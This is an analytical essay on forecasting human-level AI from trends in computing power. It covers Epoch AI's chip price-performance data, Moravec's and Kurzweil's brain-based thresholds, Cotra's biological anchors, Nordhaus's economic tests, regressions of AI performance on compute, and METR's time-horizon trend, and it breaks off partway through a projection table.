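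Epoch AI calculates average performance per dollar for each quarter by dividing the combined peak performance of all chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. It counts an operation on 8-bit numbers as twice as much work as one on 4-bit numbers, so chips don't appear faster just because they use less precise arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) instead tracks individual GPUs used to train major AI models. Epoch's average better estimates what buyers received for their money, because an excellent chip that hardly anyone can buy has little effect on it.

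The 49 percent is an average over two very different periods, since progress came in jumps, as it did with transistor density. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched from Nvidia's H100 generation to its successor, Blackwell. The price of the H100 itself fell only from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

Epoch repeatedly resampled the twelve quarters to get a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent a year. Those quarters contain only one large change of generation, so they are a weak basis for estimating how often such changes happen. The result also depends on the method. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters, or 40 percent a year, but the fitted line is steeper because most of the growth came late.

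A comparison over a longer period gives a rate close to Epoch's. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore increased about 37-fold in nine years, or doubled every 1.7 years. These figures are for peak performance, but a chip's performance in practice depends on software, memory and the connections between chips.

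Prices also depend on who designs the chip. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. But Google makes its chips mainly for its own use, so Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300 figure includes Nvidia's profit margin. If competition lowered that margin, performance per dollar would rise without any technical progress.

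Higher spending contributed much more to the growth in computing power than better performance per dollar did. Spending on the chips in Epoch's data rose 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Together with the 2.5-fold gain in performance per dollar, this increased the computing power sold per quarter about 40-fold. A forecaster who extrapolated only performance per dollar would have missed most of that growth.

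Epoch's quarterly series ends in 2025, so it covers only the start of the memory shortage. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a major component of these chips, and if its price rises faster than their performance improves, performance per dollar could fall over the next few quarters.

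## Dating human-level AI from hardware thresholds

A forecaster can use a price trend like the one for AI chips to date human-level AI only by also assuming a hardware threshold, which is the amount of computing power human-level AI needs. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil both based their thresholds on estimates of how fast the human brain calculates.

### From a threshold to a date

The forecaster chooses a threshold and a price at which people would start using that much computing power, usually $1,000. They then extend the trend in performance per dollar until it reaches the threshold. If growth is steady,

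date = starting date + doubling time × log2(threshold/present level).

At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI. Dividing by 8 gives 175 billion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so $1,000 bought 1.75 × 10^14. Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for the brain was 10^16 operations per second, which is 57 times as much, or 5.8 doublings. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy that much after 9.9 years, in late 2035. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports a longer doubling time of 2.5 years for general GPUs, which gives 2040.

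| Threshold (operations per second) | Doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Already reached | Already reached |
| 10^15 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 10^16 | 2035 | 2040 |
| 10^17 | 2041 | 2048 |
| 10^19 | 2052 | 2065 |

A tenfold error in the threshold is 3.3 doublings, so it moves the date by 5.6 years at the faster rate and 8.3 years at the slower one. The method is less robust than this suggests, because Moravec and Kurzweil have between them published figures for the brain from 10^12 to 10^19. That range moves the date by 40 years at the faster rate and 58 at the slower one.

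### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina because neuroscientists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina sends the brain about a million signals about edges and motion, roughly ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each one:

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

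The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate of the retina's computing power by 100,000 and got 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. He extrapolated the price of computing and expected $1,000 machines of that power in the 2020s.

Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. When it beat Kasparov, its specialised chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about 1/30 of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, but had no independent measurement of that efficiency. An efficiency of 1/3 or 1/300 would have seemed about as plausible.

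Anders Sandberg objected in a published commentary that the retina is unusually specialised tissue. He also compared the brain and retina by number of neurons instead of volume, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large. He concluded that Moravec's estimate was too small, but a lower multiplier would mean that the estimate was too large. Sandberg also made a separate estimate of 10^16 operations per second, based on signals between groups of neurons in the cortex. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide because evolution could as easily produce two small neurons as one large one. He conceded that the retina might be more or less efficient than the rest of the brain.

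Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, also questioned whether computing power was what held AI back. He pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need fast computers. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the main obstacle was programs' lack of knowledge, which faster hardware might not fix.

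Moravec answered with a simple model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. In this model, the hardware is ready in year 20. Firing all but ten researchers and spending the savings on supercomputers would bring that forward to year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson noted that the model was incomplete without a rule for how trials depend on researchers and computers. He wrote that if adding researchers carried no penalty, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap, then hire millions of people at once.

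### How the forecasts moved

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his estimates changed. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got 10^12 operations per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected such a supercomputer in about twenty years. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10^13, and in the 1990s he scaled by volume and got 10^14.

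Kurzweil's estimates moved the other way. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

| Forecast | Brain (operations per second) | When the hardware becomes affordable | When human-level AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million before 2010, $1,000 by 2030 | Within about 50 years |
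| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 in the 2020s | Possible before 2050 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 by about 2020 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 around 2023 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 10^14 | Already affordable | 2029 |

The last row uses the brain estimate reported in *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of Kurzweil's latest book. In a Science Friday interview, Kurzweil estimated about a trillion calculations per second, a hundred times lower still. He has not changed his date for human-level AI since 1999, although his threshold has fallen at least 200-fold.

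### Kurzweil's formula and the year 2045

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil explains why he expected computing to improve faster than exponentially. He assumes that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He also assumes that computers help people add to that knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power in use. If spending on computing were constant, W would grow exponentially. But spending also grows exponentially, so the growth rate of W rises exponentially.

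He fitted a curve of this shape to twentieth-century computers:

log10(S) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 2023,

3.4^1.23 = 4.505

6 × 4.505 − 11 = 16.03,

so $1,000 should have bought about 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second, slightly more than one brain. (A list of his dates in Computerwoche puts the same milestone at 2020.)

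AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil used a second hardware threshold to date the singularity. All human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. Kurzweil assumed that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, enough to add that much machine capacity each year in the early 2030s. He placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second and each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

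His own formula does not reach 10^26 until about 2049. AI Impacts also finds no reason why the turning point should be a billionfold excess rather than a match with all human brains. With spending fixed at a trillion dollars, the formula gives 2042 for a millionfold excess and 2055 for a trillionfold one. At the growth rate since 2005, those two thresholds would be almost 27 years apart.

The calculation leaves out software. Kurzweil says elsewhere in the book that hardware is not sufficient. He expects the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling every year. AI Impacts notes that he never compares this progress with the amount needed. Today's leading systems got most of their abilities from training on text, images and other data, so his hardware date and his software argument now concern different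 routes to AI.

### Checking the forecasts against real machines

*Halfway to the Singularity*, a 2025 essay, claims that even on Kurzweil's own data, computing power per $1,000 in 2023 was two orders of magnitude below the forecast in his 2005 book. Those data end with Google's TPU v5e chip. Kurzweil told Science Friday that the latest machine in his data did 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 per second for $1,000. His forecast formula gives a value 80 times higher.

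The TPU v5e is an AI chip, so the hundredfold claim already allows for specialised hardware. For other machines the shortfall depends on what counts as a calculation:

| Hardware | Operations counted | Per second for $1,000 | Shortfall against the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-core desktop processor, 2023 | 32-bit | 4 × 10^12 | 2,700-fold |
| AMD RX 7600 graphics card, 2023 | 32-bit | 7.9 × 10^13 | 140-fold |
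| Kurzweil's figure for the TPU v5e, 2023 | Not specified | 1.35 × 10^14 | 80-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, 2023 | 8-bit, in matrix units | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26-fold |
| Average AI chip sold, end of 2025 | 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^14 | 570-fold |

The processor row is a rough calculation from the specifications and street price of AMD's Ryzen 9 7950X. The figures for both graphics cards come from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) and its comments. The post lists only 5.2 × 10^13 for the RTX 4090, but a commenter pointed out that this leaves out the card's matrix units, which perform most AI computation. Google does not sell the TPU v5e, so any figure for its performance per dollar relies on an estimated price. The post's estimate gives 8.3 × 10^13, well below Kurzweil's figure for the same chip.

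"About a hundredfold" is therefore right for graphics cards doing ordinary arithmetic. General-purpose processors, which a reader in 2005 would have imagined in a $1,000 computer, do much worse. AI chips reduce the gap but don't close it, and the gap has since grown. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the formula implies almost ninefold growth, while Epoch AI measured about 2.5-fold.

Kurzweil's prediction for 2023 missed mostly because growth was slower than he expected. His formula implies a 220,000-fold improvement between 2005 and 2023, but he reports an 11,200-fold improvement, which accounts for a factor of 20 in the miss. The remaining factor of 4 comes from a difference in the level for 2005, which inflation partly explains. At the growth rate since 2005, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2031, eight years later than he predicted.

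Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in 2024 that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". At that growth rate, lowering the brain estimate from 10^16 to 10^14 moves the date for human-level hardware about nine years earlier, enough to cancel the delay. But $1,000 would not buy 10^26 calculations per second, the 2045 threshold, until about 2076.

*Halfway to the Singularity*, by contrast, is too pessimistic in calling 10^15 to 10^16 the most likely level for 2045. Performance per dollar would reach even the upper figure by doubling every three and a half years, half the rate Epoch AI has recently measured. The essay also reports that volunteers from the online forum LessWrong scored Kurzweil's predictions from 1999. They judged 42 percent of those for 2009 true and 46 percent false. For 2019, they judged 24 percent true and 67 percent false. Many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come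 true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction but too early.

Moravec's hardware forecasts did better. He reports that Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured over 10^13 operations per second. That met his 1988 forecast for a $10 million machine at least five years early. Judging by the prices in Grace (2015), computing in 2015 cost about three times as much as his 1998 graph implied. At Grace's conversion rate, 100 million MIPS is about 4.3 × 10^13 floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) per second. In 2023, $1,000 worth of RX 7600 graphics cards provided almost twice that, although a desktop processor was still about ten times too slow.

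The computing power Moravec predicted arrived in the decade he named, on chips designed for video games. Humanlike robots have not arrived, but he said only that they would be possible before mid-century. AI began to advance quickly as computing on this scale became cheap, which is some evidence that his threshold was roughly right.

### Biological anchors

Even with enough computing power to run a brain-sized program, someone still has to create the program. A neural network acquires its abilities through training, which takes far more computation than running it once. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, therefore based her forecast on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, instead of the brain's speed. Her report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI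 that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra did not choose a single threshold. She used six biological comparisons, or anchors, each with its own probability distribution over the training compute that would suffice with the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 5% |
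| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since neurons evolved | 10% |

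She kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

The lifetime anchor starts from an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. Over 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, that adds up to 10^24. Cotra then shifted the distribution upward because early designs are usually less efficient than biology. Evolution comes to about 10^41. For the neural-network anchors,

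training compute = operations per second × length of one trial × number of trials.

If a model uses 10^16 operations per second and needs 10^15 trials, training takes 10^31 operations when each trial lasts one second, and about 4 × 10^34 when it takes an hour to find out whether an attempt succeeded. The length of a trial therefore matters more than any plausible error in the speed of the brain, and neuroscience does not determine it.

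To turn the distribution into dates, Cotra estimated how much training compute the best-funded project could afford each year:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic progress

In Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of her distribution over training compute requirements that lies below that year's effective compute. Effective compute accounts for algorithmic progress, the factor by which better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result. Cotra's median was about 2050, with 2040 as an aggressive alternative and 2080 as a conservative one.

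Two years later she moved her median to 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate much of AI research would be enough to set off a transformation, and that such AI might need only short trials. In a 2023 discussion she gave a median of about 13 years for a related but different milestone, AI that can do nearly all jobs people can do remotely.

### What happened to the inputs

The inputs to Cotra's calculation have mostly grown faster than she assumed.

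| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years | Halved every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025 |
| Computation needed for a given result | Halves every 2 to 3 years | Halved every 9 months in computer vision |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every 2 years | $61 million in 2023, growing 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year |

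All the later estimates are from Epoch AI. If the cost of the largest training run rose in line with total spending on AI chips, it reached about $1 billion by the end of 2025, the figure Cotra had assumed.

Under Cotra's assumptions, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. Replacing only her price and algorithm trends with the faster ones, and keeping her spending trend, raises this to 5.3-fold. Starting from 10^25 operations in 2023, roughly the size of the largest run at the time, effective compute would reach a threshold of 10^34 in 2046 at the slower rate and in 2035 at the faster one. Her forecast was therefore too late by her own method, even with the biological assumptions unchanged.

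In 2023, Epoch AI published a successor that keeps the three inputs but no longer bases the threshold on the brain. It starts from a measured relation between training compute and how well a language model predicts text. As predictions improve, a judge needs a longer sample to tell the model's writing from an expert's. The threshold is the training compute at which the sample the judge needs is about as long as a scientific paper. This gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 90 percent chance by 2084.

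That range is almost sixty years wide, even though the threshold comes from data on AI models. Several inputs are still guesses. The typical sample length and the factor by which human judges are slower than ideal ones both come from an internal poll. The slowdown factor has a median of 53 but could plausibly be 10 or 290. Epoch AI also scaled the requirement down because its method gives an upper bound, and it says the output is not its researchers' overall view.

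### Whether the anchors constrain the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He compared it to dating human-level AI from the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts, which can't work because a machine with a different design will use a different amount of power. He argued that the amount of computation AI needs likewise depends on its algorithms, and nobody knows which algorithms the first human-level system will use. He also noted that Cotra's median forecast was thirty years away, as such forecasts had tended to be since long before her report.

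Yudkowsky cited Moravec as a precedent, saying he had predicted human-level AI around 2010. Readers pointed out that Moravec's 1988 book gave that date for human-level hardware in a $10 million supercomputer. Moravec had argued that nobody would use such an expensive machine to imitate one person, and that AI would not arrive until computers were cheap.

A comparison of chess programs cited in the debate supports both sides. A program from about twenty years later needed roughly 50 times less computation to match the 1995 computer champion. Hardware became more than 1,000 times cheaper over the same period, so it contributed more than the better algorithm did. But the old program could not have matched the newer one's best play on any realistic amount of hardware, so reaching that level required the better algorithm.

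Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors to bound the date and did not rely on the median as a precise estimate. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, a process that required no understanding of intelligence. Researchers with as much computation as evolution used could in principle repeat the search, and they should find a more efficient method well before they had that much. Karnofsky concluded that transformative AI was more likely than not this century, which is a much weaker claim than a median of 2050.

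The bound may itself be too low. Cotra's figure for evolution counts the computation in animal brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment, which could be far greater. Evolution may also have been lucky. Intelligent observers can only exist where it succeeded, so its success on Earth is weak evidence of how many attempts a second search would take. The bound is also too distant to reach soon, since 10^41 is sixteen orders of magnitude above the largest run of 2023. Even 5.3-fold annual growth would take 22 years to reach it, and spending would hit the limits of the world economy first.

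The anchors are useful evidence against confident claims that AI is centuries away, but much less useful for choosing between 2035 and 2060. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, or more than 40 years at Cotra's original growth rate, so the date within that range depends on how she weighted the anchors. When she revised her forecast, for example, she moved the median by ten years mainly because she reconsidered what AI would have to do.

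### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus built a growth model in which a singularity could happen, rather than assuming a threshold. He worked out which economic series should change as a singularity approached and checked whether they were changing.

In his model, everything depends on how easily information technology can replace other things. On the production side, setting aside general technical progress,

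growth of output = capital's share × growth of capital + labour's share × growth of labour.

Suppose that capital, including computers and software, grows by 10 percent a year and labour does not grow. If capital earns 40 percent of income, output grows by 4 percent a year. If it earns 80 percent, output grows by 8 percent. Capital's share rises when machines are a good substitute for workers, because as machines get cheaper, firms buy so many more that they spend a larger part of their budget on machines. As the share approaches 100 percent, output is invested in more and better capital, and growth keeps accelerating. If machines and workers are poor substitutes, cheaper machines lower capital's share, and scarce labour limits growth.

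The same logic applies to consumers. If they spend a growing share of their income on information goods as these get cheaper, the fastest-improving sector comes to dominate the economy. Otherwise their spending shifts toward things that improve slowly, such as personal care, and overall growth slows.

Nordhaus ran seven tests, mainly on US data. Five came out against an approaching singularity. Productivity growth was not accelerating, nor was wage growth, which should speed up in his model as each worker has more capital to work with. Consumers were not shifting their spending toward the products whose prices fell fastest. The other two tests were positive, since capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both risen, but so slowly that extrapolating them put a singularity about a century away.

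The productivity figures in *Halfway to the Singularity* are consistent with the negative result. American productivity rose by 112 percent between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019, or about 2.2 and 1.6 percent a year. Growth was about 2.2 percent a year from 1990 to 2004 and then 1.2 percent until 2019. The essay says that growth was slower in the later of any two consecutive periods of equal length, but this cannot be right, because the essay also describes a temporary acceleration that began in the late 1990s.

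These series end before ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover current AI. They would also give little warning of a sudden change, because an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described could begin in a few companies' data centres and would show up in national statistics only after the new systems had spread through the economy. But Nordhaus's tests can be repeated every year, and faster productivity growth would reverse the result on productivity. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites a McKinsey estimate that AI could raise productivity growth to between 3.5 and 4 percent a year, well above the average for 1950 to 1984.

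## Regressions of AI performance on computing power

Nordhaus looks for the effects of AI in national statistics. A more direct approach is to measure how well AI systems do a task and regress that on the computing power they use. The response variable is then a measure of AI performance, unlike in the 2021 study, where it was the calendar year.

### Five fields over several decades

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field they fitted

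performance = a + b × log10(computing power)

so b is the improvement that goes with ten times as much computing power. For chess, performance is a program's rating on the Elo scale, and computing power is the number of positions it examines per second. The chess data run from 1957 to 2019. The Go regression uses 104 observations, nearly all the usable ones being from after 1990. For weather, the response is the error in the temperature forecasts of the American weather agency, NOAA.

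The other two fields have much weaker data. Of about 200 papers from a protein-folding contest, only five contained enough information to estimate the computing power used. The oil regression predicts BP's success rate in exploratory offshore drilling. Thompson and colleagues had planned to include three more oil companies but dropped two for lack of data and one because they did not trust its figures.

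The table compares their main results with a second set, for which they replaced each value with its change from the previous one.

| Field | Effect of 10 times the computing power | R-squared | Effect estimated from changes | R-squared, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | +242 Elo | 0.88 | +93 Elo | 0.03 |
| Go | +246 Elo | 0.49 | +209 Elo | 0.24 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | −0.33 °F error | 0.94 | −0.21 °F | 0.37 |
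| Weather, 7 days ahead | −0.30 °F error | 0.73 | −0.17 °F | 0.03 |
| Protein folding | +6.7 points out of 100 | 0.87 | +7.5 points | 0.95 |
| Oil drilling success | +43 percentage points | 0.85 | +22 points | 0.18 |

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in these fields. Those percentages are R-squared values, and the share of the improvement is a different quantity. In Go, the logarithm of computing power rose by 0.29 a year, so the equation attributes

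246 × 0.29 = 71 Elo points a year

to computing power, out of an average gain of 84. That is 85 percent, although R-squared is only 0.49.

### Whether a common trend could produce the results

Performance and computing power both rose for decades, so some of the fit could be spurious. Thompson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using changes in the two variables rather than their levels. The fit became much worse in every area except protein folding, where only four changes were available. For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, the effect of computing power was no longer statistically significant.

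The slopes held up better than R-squared did. With the slopes from the changes, computing power would still account for about 72 percent of the yearly improvement in Go and 62 percent in three-day weather forecasts. The chess result is hard to use. It relies on 82 changes, but the original regression had only 31 observations, so the two regressions can't have used the same data. Its typical error is also 1,767 Elo points, which is ten times that of the original regression and about half the rating of the best program.

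Thompson and colleagues point out that differencing is a demanding test because programmers may need time to exploit a new computer. They base their causal claim mainly on experiments in the fields themselves. NOAA, for example, can give a forecast two hours of computing time instead of the usual one-hour limit and see whether it improves. The Deep Blue team's own estimate was 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed, close to the regression's 242.

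For protein folding, however, an experiment gives a much smaller effect than the regression. The Rosetta@home project gave the same program more computing power and left everything else unchanged. The published coefficient for the hardest proteins is 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 points out of 100, for each tenfold increase in computing power. That is about a twentieth of the 6.7 points in the table. (The text gives the gain as 3 percent, but even 3 points would be less than half of 6.7.) The regression compares different programs, including two versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which had better methods as well as more computing power. Because it has only five observations and one predictor, it attributes the gains from both to computing power.

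The oil regression has a related problem. It estimates that the success rate for a given amount of computing power fell by 14 percentage points a year because the easy sites were already gone, while growth in BP's computing power added about 10 points a year. Both estimates come from a single company whose computing power rose fairly steadily, so it is hard to separate the two trends with these data.

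In all these fields, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. If that growth slows, the equations predict slower improvement even if computers keep getting faster.

### Comparing language models of the same age

Language models provide better data for separating the effect of computing power from that of release date, because developers release large and small models at about the same time. Suppose each year's largest model uses ten times as much training compute as the previous year's and scores 20 points higher on a test. Those models alone cannot show how much of the gain comes from computing power and how much from better methods.

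Now suppose each year's developers also release a model with a tenth of the compute, and it scores 12 points lower than the large one. The developers had the same methods available for both models, so the difference suggests that a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 12 points. The remaining 8 points a year would come from better methods.

Comparing the performance of two models shows the effect of compute only if they differ in size and nothing else. The companies with the most computing power may also have the best researchers, which would exaggerate the effect. Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones, which would make the effect look too small.

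### How fast training methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used this kind of variation to estimate how quickly better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given result. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on standard collections of text. The response is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They started from an established scaling law, in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and more data:

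loss = A/(effective parameters)^α + B/(effective data)^β

effective parameters = actual parameters × e^(g × (year − reference year))

Effective data has the same form but its own growth rate. A model from a later year therefore performs as though it were larger and had been trained on more text. The year is only one of the predictors.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the ends of that interval imply that the compute needed fell by a factor of between about 190 and 17 million. Their central figure is 22,000. They add that they never observed so large a gain directly, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with a compute budget close to today's.

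They chose their equation from about 90 versions by leave-one-out cross-validation. Their preferred version had an error of 0.0486, compared with 0.0485 for the best one, which has two more parameters. Cross-validation was decent at identifying equations that predict loss, but it could not determine the rate of progress. The 95 percent range for the halving time was 1.5 to 17.6 months across the ten best versions.

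New methods and larger budgets usually arrived together, and this multicollinearity makes their effects hard to separate. When Ho and colleagues excluded all transformer models, they had about half the data and an interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months, which does not rule out that methods got worse.

They also estimated that larger models and data sets produced 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance and better methods the rest. Compute therefore probably contributed more than better methods, but how much more is very uncertain.

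### Gains that depend on scale

The equation by Ho and colleagues assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The separate gains, including the one from switching to transformers, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was a factor of 7.9.

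They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The advantage grew with scale. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Extending these curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations gives

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

where 352 is the gain from switching to early transformers, 3.7 comes from a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6 covers everything else. (Gundlach and colleagues give 3,360 before rounding.) At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only about 20.

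This affects any regression that includes the year. If researchers invented nothing after the transformer but kept increasing their budgets, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would still grow every year. The regression would then appear to show continuing progress in methods, even though only the amount of compute had changed.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that a series of increasingly large models of one modern type improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. The same series does not improve relative to ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays constant at twofold.

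Gundlach and colleagues compare their total of 3,360 with the earlier 22,000, which is about 6.5 times as large. But their total covers 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues calculated 22,000 for 2014 to 2023. Over eleven years, the yearly rates of 2.1-fold and 2.8-fold would produce totals that differ by a factor of about 27. Better data, which the experiments did not cover, may explain some of the gap. The experiments also used models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than leading models, so the figure of 352 depends heavily on the curves keeping their shape at larger scales.

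*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple formulas for capability C, given training compute T and the quality of methods A:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

If capability equals A × T, dividing it by compute gives A. If capability equals min(A, T) × T, better methods help only when there is enough compute to use them. For example, if A is 100 and compute rises from 1 to 10, capability rises from 1 to 100. Dividing by compute would suggest that methods had improved tenfold, although A did not change. The paper also offers another reading of the LSTM result. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected budgets to grow, and might have found different ones if budgets had stayed small.

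Cotra's forecast multiplied algorithmic progress by spending as if the two were independent. If the best methods only work well at large scale, a slowdown in spending would also slow algorithmic progress.

### From loss to test scores

People care more about what a model can do than about its loss. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI tested whether training compute predicts scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. He fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and used the curves to predict the scores of models with ten times the compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average over a varied set of difficult tasks and 18 points for single tasks. A forecaster could therefore predict roughly how good the next model would be overall, but not which abilities it would have.

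Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined results from about 100 public models from many developers. They found that a few underlying measures of ability accounted for most of the differences in scores. Within each family of models, ability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but some families reached higher ability than others with the same compute. The researchers could use smaller models to predict how large models would perform on complicated tasks, and could predict some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly.

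A benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, which assumes roughly that

probability of success = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. Models that took different tests can then share one scale, provided enough of the tests overlap. Epoch AI gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, 167. It estimates a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

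The index shows whether progress has sped up, but its points have no meaning outside the index. Nobody knows how many points correspond to human-level AI, or whether the next 14 points will matter as much in practice as the last 14.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures AI performance in a more familiar unit, human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. It doesn't measure how long the AI itself works.

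For each model, METR fits

log-odds of success = a − b × log2(human minutes)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero at 50 percent. If a is 6 and b is 1, the 50 percent horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. An 80 percent chance requires log-odds of 1.39, which reduces the same model's horizon to 24 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The estimated rate depends strongly on the starting year. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks, and its January 2026 table lists a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 but 89 days from 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 95 percent intervals for the doubling time of 162 to 223 days from 2019 and 107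 to 161 days from 2023.

The next table projects forward at each rate from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and has a time horizon of 320 minutes in METR's table. The working month of 167 hours and the working year of 2,000 hours come from *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026).

| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Horizon of one working month | Horizon of one working year |
|---|---|---|---|
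| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | June 2030 |
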